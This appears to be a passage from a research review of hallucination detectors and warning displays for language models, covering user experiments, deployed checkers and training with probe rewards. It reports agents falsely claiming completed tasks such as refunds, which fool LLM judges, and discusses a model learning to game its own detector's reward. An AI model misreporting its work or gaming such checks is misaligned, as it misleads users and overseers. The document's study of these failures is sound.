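A test has to assume something about how conditions have changed. Liu and colleagues prove that if the operator knows only a limit on how much more common any question has become, no valid test can reliably certify the gates that should pass, however much data it has. Their test therefore assumes that the frequency of every question within a group has changed by the same factor. When they simulated data that broke this assumption in a harmful way, the test issued false certificates, and the unlabelled questions showed no sign of the problem. The test also assumes that the chance of an error on each question has not changed. Replacing the model with a newer version would usually break that assumption, even if users kept asking the same questions.

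## Experiments with people who see the warnings

A flag prevents harm only if the reader notices it and checks or rejects the faulty passage. In experiments, warnings often change how much people rely on an AI's answer, but less often help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The best results come from tests where the flags were accurate or the reader could easily check the flagged passage.

### Highlighted words in medical answers

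In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Four of the answers were wrong. Nearly all the participants had degrees, and none worked in medicine. Before deciding, they could follow links in the answer or search the web.

The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays. One group saw the plain answer, and another saw a single uncertainty score that the model gave its whole answer. A third group saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step. The fourth group saw the less probable words shaded in red.

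| Display | Agreement, all answers | Agreement, right answers | Agreement, wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.674 | 0.827 | 0.517 | 0.657 |
| One score for the answer | 0.657 | 0.766 | 0.551 | 0.617 |
| A score for each step | 0.669 | 0.820 | 0.519 | 0.646 |
| Highlighted words | 0.730 | 0.886 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when words were highlighted (0.573) than when they saw the plain answer (0.517), whereas a useful warning would lower this agreement. Elsewhere the paper gives 58.3% and 47.2%, a larger gap in the same direction. Agreement with right answers was also higher, by about the same amount. Because half of the answers were wrong, the two increases nearly cancelled out and accuracy hardly changed.

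Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant interaction between display and correctness, so they have no evidence that highlighting affected right and wrong answers differently. But each group judged only 192 wrong answers, so the difference of 0.056 on those answers has a margin of error of about 0.10, even if every judgement was independent. The overall rise in agreement was statistically significant, but the study compared three displays with the plain answer on about ten measures. One or two of these roughly 30 comparisons would probably pass the usual 5% test by chance.

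The effect on accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong, the same rates of agreement would have raised accuracy from 79% to 84%. People would still have accepted more of the AI's errors, but they would have gained more by deferring to it when it was right.

The highlights came from raw token probabilities, not from a trained detector. For example, a word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would score 1 − √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.40. These scores can be low when a model is confidently wrong, and the researchers did not select answers based on the quality of their scores. The result is therefore a reason not to colour words by probability alone, but people might respond differently to flags from a more accurate detector.

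The reasoning diagram did not change agreement, but it lowered the rate of link clicks from 0.557 to 0.318 and the rate of web searches from 0.342 to 0.247. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. Participants who saw the diagram were also less confident in their own answers, at 3.96 on a five-point scale compared with 4.25 for those who saw no warning.

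### When highlighting lowers reliance

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) found that similar highlighting made people follow an AI's advice less. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered each question without help, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

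One group saw words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. Another group saw a fixed reminder to verify the information, and a third saw advice that implied an answer without stating it. The table covers only logic questions where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
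|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Fixed reminder | 71% | 44% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% |

People who saw highlights followed wrong advice less often. They also seemed to follow right advice less often, but that drop was not statistically significant. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Those who saw highlights also gained more confidence after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one, and they rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

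The two experiments therefore found opposite changes in reliance, and neither showed much sign that highlighting helped people tell good answers from bad. The difference may come from the tasks. Bo and colleagues' participants had already committed to an answer, so a red word gave them a reason to keep it. People facing obscure medical questions in the other experiment may have had no answer of their own to keep. No one has tested this explanation by running both procedures on the same questions.

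The fixed reminder was the only addition that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed, and it did so only on the two logic questions, not on the jars. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on AI advice in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while more specific information looked more promising. In one study they reviewed, people caught more errors after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail.

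### What people take "confidence" to mean

Suppose the chatbot's reply about withholding rent carries the label "85% confidence". The tenant could take this to mean that the whole reply has an 85% chance of being right, or that 85% of its statements are right. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, heard both readings in interviews with eight regular AI users, all under 30. Other interviewees thought the number measured how much of the answer came from its source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

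These readings lead to different behaviour. A tenant who expects 15% of the statements to be wrong has a reason to look up the cited case, but one who thinks the system has checked everything does not. Better calibration would not fix this, because even a score that matches the true error rate exactly can mislead someone who thinks it measures something else.

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. About 95% said they verified answers at least sometimes, most often by looking for more information online or reading the AI's sources. Asking the AI how confident it was was among the least common methods. Yet 79% said it was important to know when an AI was unsure about health or medical advice.

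In the main experiment, 5,151 people each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. The answer was either right or badly wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. Some people saw no indicator of reliability, and others saw a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, or source icons with cautious or confident wording.

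The type of indicator had small effects on first impressions. It explained about 0.3% of the variation in trust, after allowing for the other factors. Percentages scored lowest on trust, and the largest significant differences were between them and two other indicators, the confidence label and the source icons. The label scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than percentages. If ratings follow bell curves, a random person who saw the label would give a higher rating than a random person who saw a percentage about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Most interviewees had preferred percentages, so stated preferences did not predict which display people would trust.

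The confidence level shown by the indicator also made little difference. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked low-confidence at 3.62, still well above the midpoint. Their average ratings of right and wrong answers differed by almost exactly the same amount.

Warren and colleagues then revealed whether the answer was right. The type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while trust in right and wrong answers differed by 1.9 standard deviations. This is unsurprising, since readers who know whether an answer is right don't need an estimate, and it isn't evidence that indicators are useless before the reveal. Trust fell further after high-confidence labels than after low-confidence ones, which is the more practical finding. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious labels may be preferable,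 since people judge confidently presented errors harshly.

The experiment measured opinions of a screenshot, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have followed the advice or checked it. The researchers also assigned the high and low confidence labels independently of whether the answer was right, so participants could not have used them to spot errors.

### Warnings that helped

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which participants used an AI search tool to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, people often relied on the tool when it was wrong. In the second, participants who saw possible errors highlighted in colour spotted incorrect information substantially more often and made more accurate decisions overall. The task suits highlighting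 well because each choice depends on a few numbers and a reader can quickly look up a doubtful one, which may not be possible with a hard medical question.

*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) used flags from an actual detector. Twelve people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents, using AI answers that the researchers had inserted errors into. GPT-5 compared each sentence of the answers with the documents and labelled it as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. Participants could also open the documents.

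Without highlights, participants got 78.1% of the quiz questions right. This rose to 84.4% when one colour marked all suspect sentences, and to 87.5% when separate colours marked contradictions and unsupported statements. Adding written explanations gave 86.9%. The study had few participants, but each used every display, and together they gave 2,880 quiz answers.

The detector was far better than most of those in the earlier transfer tests. It flagged all 104 sentences that contained errors and only 19 of the 501 sound ones, so 85% of its flags were correct. It was this accurate because it had the documents and because the errors were planted. The result shows that people can benefit from accurate flags, but not that they would benefit from a probe working without a reference on a new kind of question. In a later exploratory test, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels and found lower quiz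 accuracy.

Participants ranked the display with explanations as the most useful, although it did not raise their scores further. There is also reason for caution about explanations in general. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Clickable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. A flag that links to evidence may therefore be more useful than one that adds another paragraph of AI text.

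Two 2025 studies by Hyo Jin Do and colleagues also report benefits, mainly in trust. According to Warren and colleagues, one found that highlighting phrases by their factuality made answers easier to check and raised trust compared with plain text. The other found that removing false information can raise trust. Higher trust is a benefit only if the remaining text is reliable, and readers who never see the deleted text can't judge whether the system deleted the right part. An earlier study, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), found a useful drop in trust. People who had first rated an answer with several errors as accurate trusted it less after seeing its factuality scores, though the researchers had written both the answer and the scores by hand.

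### Attention, reassurance and fatigue

Flags could help by directing a reader's limited time to the weakest passages. The most detailed evidence for this comes from *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 18 people checked long answers from the small model Qwen3-8B before passing them to a teammate. Each person could check only five items per answer. The study used two displays, both based on the same detector, which was trained on the model's generation signals. The simpler display labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, marked smaller passages, ranked them, explained what might be wrong and suggested how to check.

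Participants chose what to check better with U-Lens than with the simpler display, spending an average of 0.13 of their five checks on items without errors instead of 1.75. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their verdicts on the checked items were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% with the simpler display, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Every group in the experiment saw flags, so it compares two ways of presenting a detector's scores and doesn't measure the benefit of having them. The answers came from prompts that were new to the detector, but Mei and colleagues had trained it on the same three types of answer (biographies, accounts of events and scientific explanations) from the same model.

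The same focus can make readers neglect the rest of the text. In interviews, six of the 18 participants worried that targeted reading could fragment their understanding or narrow their attention. One admitted not reading the unmarked content carefully, and another said that "there is no way I would verify that sentence" if U-Lens had left it unmarked. A third, by contrast, spent extra time looking for problems outside the marked passages. Mei and colleagues did not report how many errors remained in the unmarked text.

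*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence that visual marks can wrongly reassure people. Its highlights link statements in an answer to facts in the question, so they mark support instead of doubt. They helped people under time pressure to recognise right answers, but tended to fool people into accepting wrong ones. An unmarked sentence in a display of doubtful passages might reassure readers in a similar way. That could also explain the higher agreement in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, if wrong answers contained little red, but the researchers did not test this.

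Reassurance matters most when a detector misses many errors. Let r be the detector's recall, a the share of flagged errors that readers still accept, and m the share of missed errors that they accept. Then

share of all errors accepted = r × a + (1 − r) × m

Suppose readers of plain text accept 50% of errors. When a detector adds flags, they accept 20% of the errors it flags but 70% of the errors it misses, because they take unmarked text as verified. If the detector's recall is 70%, readers accept 35% of all errors, so the flags help. If recall falls to 29%, they accept about 55%, which is worse than with no flags. The break-even recall is (70 − 50) / (70 − 20), or 40%.

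The acceptance rates are invented, but the two recall figures come from the earlier calculation, which used an AUC of 0.90, typical of a good probe on familiar inputs, and an AUC of 0.70, typical of the better results on new data. The same display could therefore protect readers on familiar questions but mislead them on unfamiliar ones, and nothing on the screen would show the difference.

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after too many false ones. Bo and colleagues mention it as a reason a fixed reminder might lose its effect over time, but none of the experiments described here tested it, and most were too short to. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants answered eight questions in about 24 minutes, and Bo and colleagues' answered four in about ten. Each person in Kamei and colleagues' experiment worked through 80 answers, but most of the flags they saw were correct.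 Where errors are rare, most flags can be false alarms, and a reader might learn to ignore them within days.

### Testing real flags on unfamiliar inputs

To test whether flags help on a new kind of input, researchers would have to change the input while keeping the detector and its threshold fixed. They could train a probe on answers about tenancy law and use it unchanged on summaries of commercial contracts. One group of participants would see plain text, a second would see the probe's flags, and a third would see the same number of flags in random places, to separate the value of the detector from the effect of coloured text. Repeating the comparison on new tenancy questions would show how much of the benefit is lost when the kind of input changes.

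Average accuracy would not be enough, because it mixes together four situations that call for different behaviour.

| Passage | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False | Does the reader check it and reject it? | Does the reader accept it more often than in plain text? |
| True | Does the reader lose time or wrongly reject it? | Does the reader save time by accepting it? |

The researchers would also need to record what happens between seeing a flag and making a decision. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Of the 18 studies they tabulate, nearly all examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. People who accept a flagged error may have overlooked the flag, understood it and decided not to check, or checked and failed to find the error. A clearer display would help only those who overlooked the flag.

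Errors that the detector misses are the hardest to study because they are rare. Suppose people accept 50% of missed errors without warnings and 60% with them. Detecting that difference would take about 390 judgements of missed errors in each group, by the usual statistical standards and assuming the judgements are independent. If 10% of passages are false and the detector catches 70% of the false ones, only 3% of passages contain a missed error. Each group would then have to judge about 13,000 passages, or more than 400 long answers with 30 names and dates each.

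Planting extra errors would allow a smaller experiment, but it would make more of the flags correct, which would hide the effect of false alarms. Researchers could therefore measure reassurance in a short experiment with many errors, and fatigue in a longer one with a realistic error rate. The longer experiment would have to track how often the same people check flags each week.

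## Detectors in working systems

The experiments with readers used prepared answers, and most of the earlier tests used benchmark questions. An operator needs to know how often flags are right on the questions customers ask, and companies have published very little about this. No one seems to have published a reference-free token-level detector's recall and precision on live traffic. The nearest evidence comes from software built for practical use, a legal chatbot that experts tested, and a large set of real peer reviews.

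Companies sometimes publish their models' error rates. For the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI measured errors on ChatGPT's production traffic, with web browsing enabled. The share of answers with at least one major incorrect claim was 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking, 11.6% for gpt-5-main, 20.6% for GPT-4o and 22.0% for o3. These figures are useful as base rates, but they don't measure how well a detector would find the errors.

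### HaluGate: checking answers against tool results

vLLM, an open-source project whose software runs language models, released a detector called HaluGate in December 2025. Chatbots often call a tool, such as a database lookup, before they answer, and HaluGate uses the tool's result as a reference. In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The tool returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, but the model answers that the tower was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate uses a separate small model for each of three steps:

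1. A classifier reads the prompt and decides whether the answer will need a fact check. Poems, opinions and programming help go through unchecked.
2. A token-level model reads the tool result, the question and the finished answer. It marks the spans of the answer that score above a threshold (0.8 by default), here "1950" and "500 meters".
3. A third model compares each span with the tool result. It labels the span as a contradiction or as unsupported, and drops the flag if the tool result supports the span after all.

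When HaluGate flags a reply, the operator chooses whether it attaches a warning to the reply's technical headers for other software to read, inserts a warning into the text, blocks the answer or only logs the problem.

If a prompt needs a fact check but no tool result exists, HaluGate skips the second and third steps and marks the answer as unverified. The tenant's question about withholding rent would get this mark whether the model cited a real case or an invented one. HaluGate therefore does not detect hallucinations when it has no reference, a limitation that vLLM lists.

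Even with a reference, the token-level model has an F1 of only 59%. According to vLLM, it misses nearly half of hallucinations, and a third of its flags are false. The third model can remove false flags but can't catch errors the second model missed, because it receives only the spans the second model passes on. vLLM reports no recall or precision for the three steps together and no results from live use.

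The first classifier can also cause misses. It was 96.4% accurate on validation data, but real prompts can be both factual and creative. A tenant might ask for a letter to the landlord that sets out the law on repairs. If the classifier labeled this prompt creative, nothing would check the legal claims in the letter.

### A legal chatbot that asks questions

*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on a chatbot that advises Indian consumers about complaints. The chatbot retrieves passages from a legal database and answers with Llama-3.1-8B. Legal experts held 115 conversations with it, averaging about seven turns, on deliberately specific and difficult issues. The researchers compared two general detectors, LettuceDetect and HHEM, with their own, HalluDetect.

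| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 97% | 31% |
| HHEM 2.1 | 98% | 28% |
| HalluDetect, using Llama-3.1 | 81% | 55% |
| HalluDetect, using GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 54% |

The general detectors raised more than two false flags for every correct one. Anaokar and colleagues attribute this to the suggestions, questions and common sense in the chatbot's replies, which aren't false even though no retrieved document supports them. In a conversation about an injury at a tattoo parlour, LettuceDetect flagged polite phrases and a question about whether the user had any evidence. Both detectors were designed for single questions and answers, so a conversation was a new kind of input for them.

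HalluDetect first uses a language model to list possible hallucinations, giving it a summary of the conversation and twice as many retrieved passages as the chatbot had. It then rates each one from 1 to 5 for severity and discards those below 4. This removes most harmless remarks, but nearly half of the remaining flags are wrong. In one case, HalluDetect flagged an email address in a draft letter because it was not in the legal database, although the user had supplied it earlier in the conversation.

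The comparison may favour HalluDetect because annotators marked its flags as right or wrong and added any errors they thought it had missed. An error that only LettuceDetect caught could therefore count as a false alarm if the annotators overlooked it. Errors that nobody noticed would also make every detector's recall look too high.

HaluGate's token-level model follows LettuceDetect's design, but it missed nearly half of the errors in vLLM's test. LettuceDetect caught almost all of the errors in the legal conversations, but raised so many false alarms that the real errors were hard to pick out. The tests used different thresholds and scoring units, so they can't show which detector is better. They do show that an operator can't expect the rate of missed errors or false alarms in a developer's test to hold in a new setting.

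### Twenty errors in 1,161 peer reviews

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare test at a natural error rate. Two experts compared 1,161 reviews from NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, with the papers under review, without seeing any detector's output. They found hallucinations in 20 of the reviews (1.7%). People wrote these reviews, so the errors are human, but they fit the study's definition of hallucination as a claim that the reviewed paper contradicts or doesn't support. For instance, one reviewer wrote that a system used the language model Phi-3 when the model in the paper was Phi-2.

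The researchers then ran six detectors on the same reviews. They had tuned two of them on reviews from another conference, ICLR, into which a language model had inserted errors. The table leaves out the weakest detector, an untuned Qwen2.5-7B.

| Detector | Errors found, of 20 | Sound reviews flagged, of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5% |
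| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, tuned | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 16 | 264 | 6% |

The tuned Qwen3-32B found all 20 errors, but it flagged 272 reviews to do so. Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model that the researchers prompted but did not tune, found 85% of the errors with a false positive rate of 0.3%. The difference in false alarms is far too large to be chance, but with just 20 errors, the difference in recall could be. The data are compatible with a true recall of 83% to 100% for the tuned model and about 62% to 97% for Claude.

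The tuned model's precision is low mostly because errors are rare. On a set of NeurIPS reviews, half of which contained a planted error, its precision was 87% and its recall 85%. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 13%, which would give a precision of only about 10% at a base rate of 1.7%. On real reviews, the false positive rate was 22%, which lowered precision further, to 7%.

A separate check gave a similar result. Lin and colleagues ran their tuned detector on 13,803 real reviews, examined 200 consecutive flags by hand and found that 11 (5.5%) were correct. In some of the false alarms, the flagged claim was doubtful, but the reviewer had repeated it from the paper under review, which exaggerated, rather than invented it.

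These detectors had a reference to check against, since each prompt contained evidence from the paper along with a sentence from the review. Lin and colleagues don't state how much of the paper each detector received in the test on real reviews. The tuned models were trained on inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, too short for most conference papers, while some prompted models in the main benchmark received the full text. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from receiving more of the paper.

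### What the large companies offer

Microsoft, Google and Amazon also sell developers cloud services that check whether an answer is grounded in supplied text, according to *Hallucination Detection Comparison* by Blue Guardrails, which sells a competing tool.

OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, a similar check for developers, searches a store of the developer's documents and asks a language model whether they contradict or fail to support the answer's claims. OpenAI tested it on 300 statements written for the purpose, half of them false, using 15 financial filings from three companies. AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.93, depending on the checking model. Adding documents can make the check worse, because the search returns more irrelevant passages. With the default model, AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.80 when the store grew from 1 to 105 megabytes.

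No leading laboratory appears to have announced in 2026 that its chatbot warns users of likely hallucinations without using a reference. This is only weak evidence that no such feature exists, since Anthropic or Google could have described one on their product pages without attracting news coverage. A laboratory could also run a detector internally without disclosing it.

OpenAI has instead described training the model itself to admit uncertainty. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to give a specific answer to 52% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 1% for the older o4-mini. The user sees an ordinary reply, with no separate detector or score.

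### Choosing what a flag triggers

The best response to a flag depends on how much harm a false alarm does and whether there is a more reliable way than the detector to check the output.

| Response | Cost of a false flag | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the user | The user's attention | A user who heeds the warning and can check |
| Withhold the answer | A correct answer | Few false flags |
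| Search for evidence | A few seconds and a search fee | A source that covers the claim |
| Ask a second model | Another model call | A checker that makes different mistakes |
| Send to a person | A reviewer's time | Enough staff for the number of flags |
| Ask the model to correct itself | A correct claim, if the model changes it | A model that can recognise its error |

Warnings are easy to add, but their effect is uncertain. Warren and colleagues found that confidence indicators had only small effects on readers' first impressions. Withholding answers is more reliable but can lose many correct ones. In the SimpleQA test, a gate removed about half of the correct answers.

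An imperfect detector is more useful when the system runs a search on each flagged item, because a false flag then leads only to an unnecessary search. Suppose a legal answer contains 30 names and dates, 5% of them false, and the detector has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%. It would flag about four items, so the system could look up those instead of all 30. If a case database had no entry for *Hartwell v. Osmond Properties*, the system could remove the citation with far more confidence than the detector's score alone would justify. The search would not help with the 30% of false items that the detector missed.

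A second model can play the same role. Lin and colleagues suggest using their tuned detector to narrow down the reviews and letting a person or a stronger model make the final decision. If Claude read only the 272 flagged reviews and gave the same verdicts as before, it would still find 17 errors and raise at most three false alarms. The combination would find no more errors than Claude alone, but Claude would read 77% fewer reviews. How useful this is depends on how much less the detector costs to run than Claude.

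However, a less capable model is sometimes the better checker. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied AI agents that tell a customer a task is complete when it isn't, for example by announcing a refund that the database doesn't contain. The study used 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with known outcomes. Five language models acting as judges did little better than chance at distinguishing these false claims from real successes, with AUCs of at most 0.64, even when they had the full task specification. They tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence that the task was done. A simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs had an AUC of 0.83 on new tasks. All five judges were older than Claude Opus 4.7, so a current model might do better.

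Advani recommends sending the classifier's flags to human reviewers and warns that its precision is too low for the system to act without a person. Flagging 10% of conversations caught 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge, and half of the classifier's flags were correct. In 1,000 conversations, reviewers would read 100 and find about 50 false claims, and miss about 20 in the other 900.

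### Correction by the model itself

Correcting an answer preserves more of it than withholding it does, but the model has to recognise and repair its own mistake. Prasad and colleagues built a probe-based system in which the model properly corrected or withdrew only about a third of its hallucinations, yet the total number of hallucinations fell by 58%.

The repairs themselves accounted for only 13 percentage points of that reduction. Another 10 came from training, which made the model hallucinate less even without the probes, and the rest came from leaving the corrections in the text. When the system stored the corrections separately, the total reduction was 31%. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction with the probes if its corrections stayed in the text. An operator could therefore get roughly half the benefit without retraining the model, although in rare cases repeated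 corrections made the rest of the answer degenerate.

Anaokar and colleagues tried revising every answer from the Indian legal chatbot, whether or not a detector had flagged it. In simulated conversations, an extra model call to edit each draft reduced hallucinations from 0.82 to 0.45 per turn. Splitting each answer into claims and checking each one gave a rate of 0.59. Dividing the work between a simulated receptionist, paralegal, lawyer and drafter, with no separate editing or checking step, gave the lowest rate, 0.42. These counts come from HalluDetect, so they include its false alarms and may favour answers that merely contain fewer of the phrases it tends to flag.

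### Training a model on its own detector

A developer could also use a probe's scores as a training reward, but the model might then learn to get better scores without becoming more truthful. Prasad and colleagues faced this risk because they used two probes to reward good corrections and withdrawals. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could not raise its reward by changing its own hidden states. It could still have learned to write text that the probes scored incorrectly.

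They found little sign of this after 360 training steps. The share of successful repairs rose during training, as judged by a separate grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. The reward probes also chose between candidate repairs about as well from the trained model's hidden states as from the original's. The model did not simply become vaguer either, since its answers averaged 63.4 checkable claims, compared with 63.6 before training.

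This is encouraging evidence for the reward probes, but weaker evidence for the probes that detect hallucinations, because training never directly rewarded the model for avoiding their flags. Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that further training might change the result. The financial incentive to compute rewards with probes is strong. The researchers spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 steps and estimated that the same work by Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

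### Access and delay

Prasad and colleagues' system needs access to the model's hidden states and the ability to interrupt generation. A company that uses a closed model usually has neither, but it can still run detectors that need only text, such as HaluGate, HalluDetect and OpenAI's check.

Stopping a false word before it appears requires even more access, because the system needs control over how the model picks every token. *LettucePrevent* (Beccard, 2026) describes a detector that scores the most likely next tokens against a supplied document at each step and makes the unsupported ones less likely. The detector is weak, with an F1 of 0.39. In tests on RAGTruth, it significantly reduced hallucinations in only one of three models, Llama-2-7B, where they fell by 27% and running time rose by 742%.

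Beccard attributes the failures on the other two models to differences in how they divide text into tokens, since the detector was built around Llama-3.1's tokens. This explanation is doubtful because Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 also divide text differently. The detector's settings may matter more. It ran at every step with Llama-2, but with the other models it skipped steps where the model was confident, so it could miss confident errors.

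A much simpler check, which blocks any number that does not appear in the document, worked better. It reduced unsupported numbers written in digits by 65% to 86%. But it also blocks correctly calculated numbers. If a document gives revenue of 2,400 million one year and 3,100 million the next, the model can't write that revenue rose by 29%.

| System | What it needs | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Advani's classifier | Text of the finished conversation | About 1 millisecond |
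| HaluGate | Text and tool results | 76 milliseconds (median) |
| *LettucePrevent*, number check | A document and control of each token | 0.5–0.7 seconds per answer |
| *LettucePrevent*, trained detector | A document and control of each token | 8–72 seconds per answer |
| OpenAI's check | Text and a document store | 7–34 seconds (median) |

Long documents slow these checks down. HaluGate's token-level model takes about 125 milliseconds on 4,000 tokens of context and 365 milliseconds on 16,000. Both times are short compared with the 5 to 30 seconds that vLLM gives as typical for generating an answer. However, HaluGate scores finished answers, so a system that uses it to block bad ones can't show the text as the model writes it, and users may notice the wait.

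The slowest checks can matter more than the median. With GPT-5 as the checker, one in 20 of OpenAI's checks took longer than 526 seconds, or nearly nine minutes. An operator has to decide whether to release an answer when its check is taking too long or has failed. If the checking model's output is malformed, OpenAI's software reports an error but records the answer as not flagged, so an operator who looks only at the flag would mistake a failed check for a clean result.

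Some operators might use a slow method only where it is most useful. Cherif estimates that sending 40% of questions to a less compute-intensive entailment test would cut the average computation needed for checking by a factor of about 1.7. The estimated AUC would fall from 0.688 to 0.634, further weakening an already weak detector.

### After a model update

Updating the model can change how often it makes errors, what those errors look like and the hidden states that a probe reads. Based on OpenAI's production figures, a detector with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% would have a precision of 66% on answers from o3 but 26% on answers from gpt-5-thinking, solely because the newer model makes fewer major errors.

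Advani's results suggest that a new task can reduce a detector's performance more than a new model can. The classifier had an average AUC of 0.91 on conversations from a model it had not trained on, but 0.67 to 0.70 when it was trained on conversations with airline customers and tested on those with retail customers, or the reverse. A version trained on conversations with models from 2024 had an AUC of about 0.7 on those with models from 2026, though the benchmark had also changed. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, AUC rose to between 0.79 and 0.83.

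Finding 50 examples of an error can require labelling many outputs. False claims of success occurred in about 6% of Advani's conversations, so an operator would need a random sample of about 800 conversations to find 50 such claims. At the error rate in the peer reviews, the sample would need about 2,900 reviews. Labelling only flagged outputs would take less work, but the sample would exclude the errors that the detector misses, so the operator could not measure recall.

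Some developers test each change before it reaches all users. *AURA* (2026) describes a system in which language models diagnose problems in large recommendation services. Its developers compare prompts with past results before each model upgrade, and engineers review every finding. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes sending a small share of live traffic, perhaps 10%, to a new version and automatically reverting to the old one if the scores get worse. This would reveal some problems that a fixed test set misses. But the proposal uses the same automatic scoring for both versions, so a new model whose errors escape the detector would appear to have improved. Someone would have to check a random sample of unflagged answers to tell the difference.
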